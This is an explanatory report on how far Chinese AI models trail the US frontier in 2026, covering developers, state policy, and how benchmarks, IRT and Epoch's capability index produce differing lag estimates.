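# China's Gap with the US AI Frontier and the Role of State Coordination in Model Research

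## What are the frontier, the gap and state coordination?

American companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Chinese companies build their closest rivals. By several measures, the gap between the two groups narrowed during 2026. China's government has promoted AI through national plans since 2017. Whether those plans contributed to the progress depends on what the government did and which companies it helped.

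The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. General capability means performance across many kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming. The gap is the distance from the frontier to the best Chinese model, and the lag is that distance in months. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified before the US Congress in April, put the lag at "several months or more". A Bloomberg Intelligence estimate in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent by October.

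A model can fall behind without getting worse, because the frontier moves. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### How developers make a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text from websites, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts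 and a fair amount of reasoning, because these improve its predictions.

A pretrained model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers make it more useful through post-training. They usually train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This method works well for mathematics and programming because a program can often check the result. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

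Pre-training in particular takes a great deal of computing. A common rule of thumb is that training compute, the total number of operations, is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses per token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 17 days to perform them. Developers also need compute before the final run, because researchers try their ideas on smaller models first and many of the ideas fail. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had a strong reason to make N smaller or to get more out of each operation.

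US companies spend far more than Chinese companies on AI, including chips. By Chan's figures, Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. These sums include data centres that serve customers, so they overstate research spending. China is much better supplied with researchers than with money. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some of them work in the United States.

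### The developers and their owners

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Four Chinese developers matter most for the comparison, though others, including ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax, also build large models.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who started it in 2023 with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to choose investments. High-Flyer had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American export controls (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*), and DeepSeek later used the computing cluster that the fund built with them. Liang remained the largest backer when the company first took outside money in June 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). According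 to The Decoder, a state AI fund was the only outside investor in that round to get voting rights.

Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023 after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG among its shareholders. It also reports that Moonshot raised money in May 2026 from the delivery company Meituan and from China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator. Moonshot filed for its stock-market listing confidentially, so the filing does not make the size of each stake public.

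Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and has the closest ties to a university. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded it in 2019. No single shareholder controls it. Before the company went public, Tang, chairman Liu Debing and their allies together held about 37 percent of the votes, according to filings that Digitimes described. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the investors who committed to buying shares in advance included state-owned capital from Beijing.

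Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group listed in New York and Hong Kong. Unlike the other three, it can fund research from its existing business, and it also owns a stake in Moonshot, a competitor. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* mentions regulators' concerns about alleged ties between Alibaba and state entities, which the company has denied.

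So the state runs none of the four, although it has put money into at least three of them.

### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

The dates up to 2025, except the founding dates of the two startups, come from a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

- July 2017: The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of making the country a global leader in AI by 2030.
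- 2020 to late 2022: Regulators crack down on large technology companies. They halt the share sale of the payments firm Ant Group and fine Alibaba $2.8 billion.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and it becomes plain that Chinese developers have fallen behind.
- 2023: Liang founds DeepSeek and Yang founds Moonshot. In July the government issues rules for generative AI that are milder than its April draft.
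- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model close to the frontier and cheaper than comparable American ones. Nvidia loses $589 billion of market value in a day.
- August 2025: The State Council launches AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and government.
- April to June 2026: DeepSeek previews its V4 model, and Z.ai releases GLM-5.2.
- July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3. On July 27 it publishes the trained parameters, 2.8 trillion of them, together with a technical report and some of its training software, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported. That makes K3 an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run on their own machines.

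### Research, adoption and the state's instruments

Core model research makes models more capable, or cheaper to train and run. It covers their internal design, or architecture, as well as training algorithms, data methods and the systems that keep thousands of chips in use at once. DeepSeek Sparse Attention is an example. In a standard model, a mechanism called attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's design does the full calculation for only selected earlier tokens, which reduces the computing and memory needed for long texts. Chan reports that other Chinese labs, including Z.ai, have adopted it.

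Adoption is the use of existing models in firms, public services and products. For example, according to Chan's testimony, Airbnb runs its customer service agent largely on Qwen. This gives Airbnb a fast, inexpensive tool but does not itself make Qwen more capable. Adoption can help research indirectly, through revenue or what developers learn from users, but a country could do very well at one and poorly at the other.

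Some work falls between adoption and core research. Under pressure from American export controls, Chinese labs have been working with the domestic chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to fit models and hardware together. Most AI software was developed for Nvidia's chips, so engineers have to rewrite the low-level code that carries out the arithmetic on a chip, and then find out why a training run that was stable on one chip fails on another. Adapting a finished model so that a bank can run it on Huawei hardware is closer to adoption. The same kind of work belongs with core research if it lets a lab train a larger model than it otherwise could, or train one for less money. A single project can do both, and an official who funds it may be thinking only of adoption.

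State coordination means deliberate steering by central or local government. Good schools and a reliable power grid help AI developers too, but they fall outside the definition unless officials direct them towards AI. The instruments are these:

- Plans set national goals, which ministries, provinces and cities turn into programmes of their own.
- Funding comes as grants, subsidies and share purchases by government investment funds.
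- Public laboratories employ researchers on subjects that the state has chosen.
- Computing infrastructure includes data centres that governments build or sponsor, and subsidies that help model developers pay for computing time, which MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, from a German institute that studies China, describes.
- Procurement makes government a customer, as when officials bought facial recognition systems for surveillance on a large scale.
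- Standards tell developers in technical detail how to comply with the law or make their products work together.
- Rules permit, forbid or require things, and some of them shelter Chinese firms by keeping major Western competitors out of the home market.

### The claim and its tests

This report examines the claim that coordination by the Chinese state helps core model research as well as adoption. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2025) confidently credits the 2017 plan, the local plans that followed, "generous funding from state-backed venture vehicles" and lenient regulation with laying the groundwork for DeepSeek and Qwen over most of a decade. Its argument rests largely on the order of events, in which policy came before a surge in patents and some impressive models. Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, wrote more cautiously that China's AI researchers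 were "very likely benefiting" from supportive policy and government-led investment.

The fact that the 2017 plan came before China's successes is weak evidence that it caused them, because it also came before a failure. ChatGPT caught Chinese developers off guard despite five years of the plan and very large investment. Defenders can argue that such policies work slowly, since training a generation of researchers takes a decade. They may be right, but showing it would require tracing researchers from the programmes into the labs.

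A shrinking gap is also weak evidence that state coordination has advanced Chinese model research. The gap can close because the US slows down or holds back its best models. Followers can also progress more easily because they can copy published methods and distil stronger models. Chan attributes Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier to efficiency gains, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation "and other factors", and none of the four he names requires help from Beijing. A gap that stayed open wouldn't refute the claim either, since it might have been wider without the state. The state's effect is the difference between the research that took place and the research that would have taken place anyway. Nobody can observe the second, so the claim has to be tested through more specific questions.

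Accounts of the 2017 plan differ on whether state support was aimed at research. China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, points out that the plan named the theory of general AI as a research target, whereas Chan sees the national programmes as geared towards using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Support with another purpose can still help research, as a data centre meant for hospitals might, but such accidental help is poor evidence for coordination.

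Did state coordination reach the developers at the frontier? According to the Carnegie Endowment, the government spread its venture funds widely across the country, which let it invest in inland regions that private capital had passed over. DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, are in Hangzhou, near the coast, and Moonshot and Z.ai are in Beijing. State coordination can also reach a lab indirectly, for example when the lab hires people who trained in a state programme, but this counts only if someone can trace the link.

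State support can only have contributed to an advance if it came first. DeepSeek released R1 about seventeen months before it had any outside shareholders, so state investment in the company cannot have paid for that model, though it may pay for later ones. Investment that follows a success is mainly evidence that governments like to fund companies that have already succeeded.

Comparing Chinese developers that had state backing with those that did not would be the most informative comparison, but also the hardest to make fairly. There are only a handful of developers, with different founders and stocks of chips, and officials tend to choose companies that already look promising. A state-backed company might therefore do better than its rivals even if the backing contributed nothing. If subsidised computing and publicly funded training count as support, it is also doubtful that any Chinese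 developer has gone entirely without it.

Finally, the government also restricts the AI it funds, so did its support help more than its restrictions harmed? Its April 2023 draft rules would have required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard that the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was milder, though still burdensome. Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company after Chinese regulators changed their requirements, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. That presumably occupied its lawyers and investors more than its researchers, so it is weaker evidence against the claim than a rule on training data.

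## How is the gap measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Estimates of the gap that appeared within a few weeks of each other in spring 2026 disagreed, and they were not all in the same unit. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap at 2.7 percent. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the company's new model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), a US government office that tests AI models, calculated a gap of about 8 months from its own tests of the same model and thought that DeepSeek's data implied only about 2 months.

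Evaluators measure the gap in three ways. The simplest is to compare scores, either on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or in a poll of which answers people prefer. The second is to combine many benchmarks into a single capability scale. The third is to use that scale to estimate a lag in months, by finding when the leading country's models reached the level of the other country's best current model. Each step adds assumptions, which cause most of the disagreement.

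### Stanford's 2.7 percent

The AI Index took its percentage from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking in March 2026 with a rating of 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower rating.

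That division has no useful meaning, because the ratings have no natural zero. They work like chess ratings, in which only differences matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap would become 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points would make it 8.4 percent.

On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of d points gives the leader's answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of winning a vote. With a 39-point lead, people would prefer Claude's answer about 56 percent of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50 percent if the two models were equal.

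The AI Index was right that voters found the two models close, but votes measure capability imprecisely, since both models may answer an everyday question well enough that voters choose by style. The Next Web notes that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. On a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from benchmark scores, R1 has 139.7 points and OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, has 142.7, and their error ranges do not overlap.

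The AI Index also compares the 2.7 percent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the earlier figures are a different measure, the differences in scores across major benchmarks. The gap may well have shrunk a great deal, but subtracting one figure from the other can't show by how much.

### How to put models on one scale

Benchmark scores do have a zero, but a gap of a few percentage points can reflect a larger difference near the top of a test than elsewhere. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, a gap of 3 points. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, they scored 79 and 46 percent, a gap of 33 points. Yet GPT-5.5's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, were about four times V4's on both tests. The mathematics ratio is rough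 because the scores are rounded.

Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by working in odds. Test designers developed it to compare students who had answered different exam questions. CAISI treats each model as a student with a capability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The fitting program takes a table of which models solved which tasks and adjusts all the capabilities and difficulties together until the predicted probabilities match the table as closely as possible. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough to link them.

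Under this formula, the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels δ, so the ratio is the same for every task. CAISI converts the capabilities into points like those of chess ratings. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, according to the notes to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a variant that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described:

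score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark as a whole, and α is a slope that varies by benchmark. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them needs little more capability to do nearly all. A model whose capability exceeds the difficulty by half a unit scores about 62 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 88 percent on one with a slope of 4. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

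This scale has no natural zero or unit either. Adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change the fit, and neither does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Someone therefore has to fix two points by convention. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, explains that Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between scores depend on this choice, so they don't measure how much better one model is than another. GPT-5 is 15 percent above Claude on Epoch AI's scale, but 46 percent above it in the units that Ho and colleagues used for their paper, where GPT-5 had 2.65 and Claude had 1.81.

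CAISI and Epoch AI also differ in their data. CAISI runs the tests itself, under controlled conditions, and scores individual tasks. Epoch AI covers many more models by combining its own tests with results published elsewhere, which were often obtained using different methods for different models.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It ran the model on rented Nvidia chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the longest reasoning mode. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check its setup for errors.

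The suite had nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning their tasks are not public, so developers should not have been able to train on them. One is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. The other is PortBench, written by CAISI, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other seven benchmarks include CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 difficult computer-security puzzles, and SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real faults in software projects.

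| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
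| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | IRT score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 is 460 points behind GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so 460 points multiply them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 solves a harder task 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 percent of the time. V4 is only 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which should solve about 76 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

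CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model that it had evaluated. It also compared prices, which a capability scale does not measure. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in cost and capability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

### From points to months

CAISI estimated the lag by plotting frontier models' scores against their release dates and fitting a straight line for each country. The American line had reached about V4's score of 800 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, roughly 8 months before V4. If GPT-5.5 is close to the line, the line rises by about 57 points a month (460 divided by 8). The statistical error of 28 points in V4's score would then shift the lag by only half a month in either direction.

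This is a backward-looking lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) defines it as the time since the frontier reached the follower's present level, and distinguishes it from the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is G points ahead, the backward-looking lag is roughly G divided by the leader's past rate of improvement, and the forward-looking lag is G divided by the follower's future rate. The two lags are equal only if the rates are equal. For a gap of 11 ECI points and a leader that has gained 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is a little over 9 months. The forward-looking lag is about 7 months if the follower gains 18 points a year, and about 13 months if it gains 10.

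Forward-looking lags are forecasts because they depend on how fast the follower will progress. In July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. The trend line for all Chinese frontier models gave March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The steeper trend line for Moonshot's models alone gave December 2026, a lag of less than 9 months. A lag given without further description is nearly always backward-looking.

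Even a backward-looking lag requires a choice, because models come out at intervals and the follower's score usually falls between two of them. An evaluator can count from the first frontier model above that score, which gives the shortest lag, or from the last one below it, which gives the longest. Interpolation assumes steady progress between the two. A trend line smooths over all the releases. Epoch AI's scores, as they stood on September 1, 2026, allow all four calculations for V4 Pro and for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before it:

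| Method | V4 Pro (149.2 points) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0 points) |
|---|---|---|
| From the next frontier model above | 8.5 months | 5.0 months |
| From the last frontier model below | 10.4 months | 6.4 months |
| Interpolation between them | 9.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Trend line | 9.2 months | 7.6 months |

The choice of method barely changes the estimated gap for V4. For Kimi K2.6, the trend line gives a gap a month and a half longer than interpolation does, because American progress stalled in autumn 2025. The line passes 151 points at the end of August, but no released model reached that score until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they can hide a sudden break in the trend.

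The ECI therefore supports CAISI's figure for V4, even though it uses a different mix of benchmarks. It gives less support to 8 months as China's overall lag, because a country's lag depends on its best model, and Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 were both slightly ahead of V4 on the ECI that April. But the differences are small, and the error ranges overlap. V4's range, from 147.5 to 151.2 points, corresponds to a lag of about 7.5 to 11 months on the trend line.

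Points and months do not convert at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed American and other frontier models by an average of 8 points since January 2026, and that the average lag was four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The difference may be partly because the frontier moves in bursts. It rose by almost 9 points in the five months between November 2025 and April 2026. Comparing open-weight with closed models is also an imperfect proxy for comparing China with the United States, because American companies publish open-weight models too, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

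### Why DeepSeek and CAISI got different answers

DeepSeek based its estimate on standard reasoning benchmarks. V4 did better on them than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old at the time, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. CAISI looked at all of DeepSeek's published results and judged V4 to be about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This comparison produced the 2-month figure, which is smaller than DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap.

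DeepSeek's results look close to the frontier on some benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores on SWE-Bench Verified of 80.6 percent for the model and 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6. V4 also had the highest rating of the models compared on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It was much weaker on other benchmarks. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 38 percent, compared with 54 percent for GPT-5.4 and 61 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

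The dispute with CAISI comes down to three benchmarks. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter issue on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) attributed the huge difference in points to V4's low scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's table supports this. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on those three tests. Of the other six, it led on four and trailed by one point on GPQA-Diamond. Without the three tests, CAISI's results would look much like DeepSeek's.

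The three tests also carry half the weight when only the nine benchmarks V4 took are counted. CAISI weights each domain equally and divides that weight evenly among the domain's benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain, so each gets a fifth of the total, and PortBench gets a tenth. The three mathematics tests, on which V4 did very well, share a fifth.

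Brand and Lambert objected to each of the three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the remaining results with its IRT model. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't examine it. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the public leaderboard's. The scoring objection is the weakest, since CAISI scored all the models it compared in the same way. Filling in missing results is normal in IRT, but a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the method has to account for why they are missing. The estimate also assumes that the same puzzles are hard for V4 as for other models, which may not be true if V4 has an unusual mix of skills.

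CAISI stated in its report that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on results. This answers any suspicion that it picked tests because V4 would fail them, but a suite fixed in advance can still favour one model over another, so it may not be a fair sample of what models can do. CAISI also changes the suite from time to time. Its test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 used eight benchmarks in four domains, with no abstract reasoning, and only four of the eight remained in the V4 suite. CAISI had good reason to drop some of the others. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8, which leaves little to measure.

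There is also a strong argument for giving extra attention to the three tests, two of which are held out. If a public benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training text, the model can score well by remembering them, a problem called contamination. A developer can also raise a model's score legitimately by training it on similar tasks, but the gain is narrow. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, assumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. He lists ARC-AGI-2 among a few unfamiliar tests on which open-weight models are very far behind, but says they do unexpectedly well on countless others and are "genuinely strong models". Distillation might make scores uneven in a similar way.

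V4's results fit this explanation, but they don't prove it. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond require long series of actions, and V4 might be worse at those even if contamination didn't raise its scores on the tests where it did well. To separate the two explanations, CAISI would need to run V4 and American models on equally difficult public and private versions of the same test, and check whether V4's score dropped more on the private version.

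### Budgets and test setups

A model's score depends on how much it is allowed to write before answering. DeepSeek published results for V4 Pro in three modes, which use the same parameters but reason for different lengths. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 73 percent without reasoning, 89 percent in the middle mode and 90 percent in the longest. On Apex, the scores were 0.4, 27 and 38 percent. An evaluator who sets a tight limit may therefore be measuring a model's ability to work briefly as much as its overall ability.

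For tasks with many steps, the software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, also matters. It passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI used a simple harness in which the model repeatedly reasons, acts and reads the outcome. It stopped each attempt on SWE-Bench Verified after 500,000 weighted tokens, a count in which some tokens weigh more than others, and allowed a million for PortBench and the security puzzles. DeepSeek used its own harness, with up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, the most text the model could take into account at once.

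V4 scored 80.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified in DeepSeek's setup and 74 percent in CAISI's. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, scaffold and token budget. Opus 4.6 dropped much less, from 80.8 percent in DeepSeek's table to 79 percent in CAISI's tests, so the same conditions lowered V4's score more. One benchmark is not enough to tell whether the same happened on PortBench and the security puzzles, where it would have mattered more.

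Brand and Lambert want evaluators to use each model's preferred harness and write instructions suited to it. As evidence that simple setups underrate models, they point out that AI had already moved Bun, a large software project, to another programming language when benchmark results suggested it couldn't yet do this for a whole application. But Jarred Sumner made that change with Anthropic's Claude (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026), so the example shows that CAISI's kind of test can underrate American models too. Better harnesses could therefore widen the gap. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones in true performance than Lambert thinks they are.

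### What a single number leaves out

The margin of 28 points around V4's score covers statistical error but not the choice of benchmarks, which moved the estimated gap by months. Statistical models can show part of this problem. In a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use them to estimate how difficult each test item is and to separate the sources of variation in scores. But no statistical model can measure a skill that none of the benchmarks test.

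Ho and colleagues state that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better on programming than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test involving images, while Google's models tended the other way. They also warn that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight, even though the questions have not changed.

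Indexes whose makers choose the weights can differ much more. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model acts through software tools. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. A company that wants help with everyday programming may reasonably care more about the shorter lag.

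A model's ECI can also change when the model itself has not, because Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive. Claude Fable 5 scored about 160 in July 2026 and 162.5 in the September 1 data, a difference of about 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at the frontier.

### Unreleased models

All these lags compare models that developers have released, at least to some customers. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it varies. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company launched it to selected organisations only. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their strongest models that summer because of legal uncertainty about the models' ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and guesses that longer safety testing might add another month to the true lag. Outsiders know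 even less about finished but unreleased Chinese models.

Adding an unreleased American model to the comparison would increase the gap in points and the forward-looking lag, since the follower would have further to go. It would usually not change a backward-looking lag if the evaluator calculates that lag from neighbouring models. Mythos Preview was so far above the best Chinese models that it did not affect the date when the frontier passed their level. A secret model would change that date only if it had reached their level before any released model did.

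Safeguards create a similar difference between what a laboratory has and what the public can use. When UK AISI and CAISI tested hacking ability in July 2026, they switched off the safeguards on the closed American models so that refusals would not lower the scores. The results therefore reflect the most those models can do, which is the right comparison for judging research. Customers get the models with the safeguards on, so the gap may be smaller in practice for a customer who needs help with security work.

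## Is China's lag shrinking?

Nearly every estimate shows a smaller lag in 2026 than in late 2025. The lag had grown during the second half of 2025, so part of the later decline reversed that growth. The lag varies by task, from almost nothing on some programming tasks to seven months or more in research-level mathematics.

### Estimates since 2023

Epoch AI compares models on its capability scale, the ECI. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, compares models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Bloomberg Intelligence publishes a percentage gap in benchmark scores. Lambert gives his expert judgement in his newsletter, Interconnects. scaling01 calculated the lag of a single model, Kimi K3.

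| Source | Comparison | Release dates of the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
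| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American models, benchmark scores | Early 2026, May, June, September | 15, 9, 6 and 3 percent |
| Interconnects | Chinese or open-weight models and the frontier | Before and after Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 6 to 9 months, then 3 to 5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The drop from seven months to four between the two Epoch AI averages doesn't show whether the lag fell recently, mainly because the averages cover different time spans. The seven-month average includes 2023, when several of the Chinese developers had only just started. The averages also compare different groups, but this made little difference in early 2026, when the leading open-weight models on the ECI were all Chinese and Alibaba's closed models were never more than a point ahead of them.

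Some Chinese experts describe a much bigger change. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and is now two to three months behind. Epoch AI's record from 2023 to 2025 supports neither estimate, since the lags in it range from four to 14 months.

### How the ECI gap has moved

The think tank SCSP read the gap in ECI points off an Epoch AI chart for its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. Among the dates SCSP chose, Chinese developers were therefore closest to the American frontier almost two years ago.

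Epoch AI's scores from about May 2026 make it possible to follow the gap from one release to the next:

| Date | New model | Best model from the other country | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 (US) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 4.2 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (US) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.6 |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (China) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.0 |
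| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (US) | Kimi K2.5 | 9.5 |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (China) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.1 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (US) | Kimi K2.6 | 7.8 |

The gap widens whenever an American company releases a better model and narrows when a Chinese one does. China therefore looks surprisingly close on the day of a Chinese launch, but may not three days later. Chinese progress on this scale also nearly stopped between late July and the start of December 2025, when the best Chinese score rose by less than a point.

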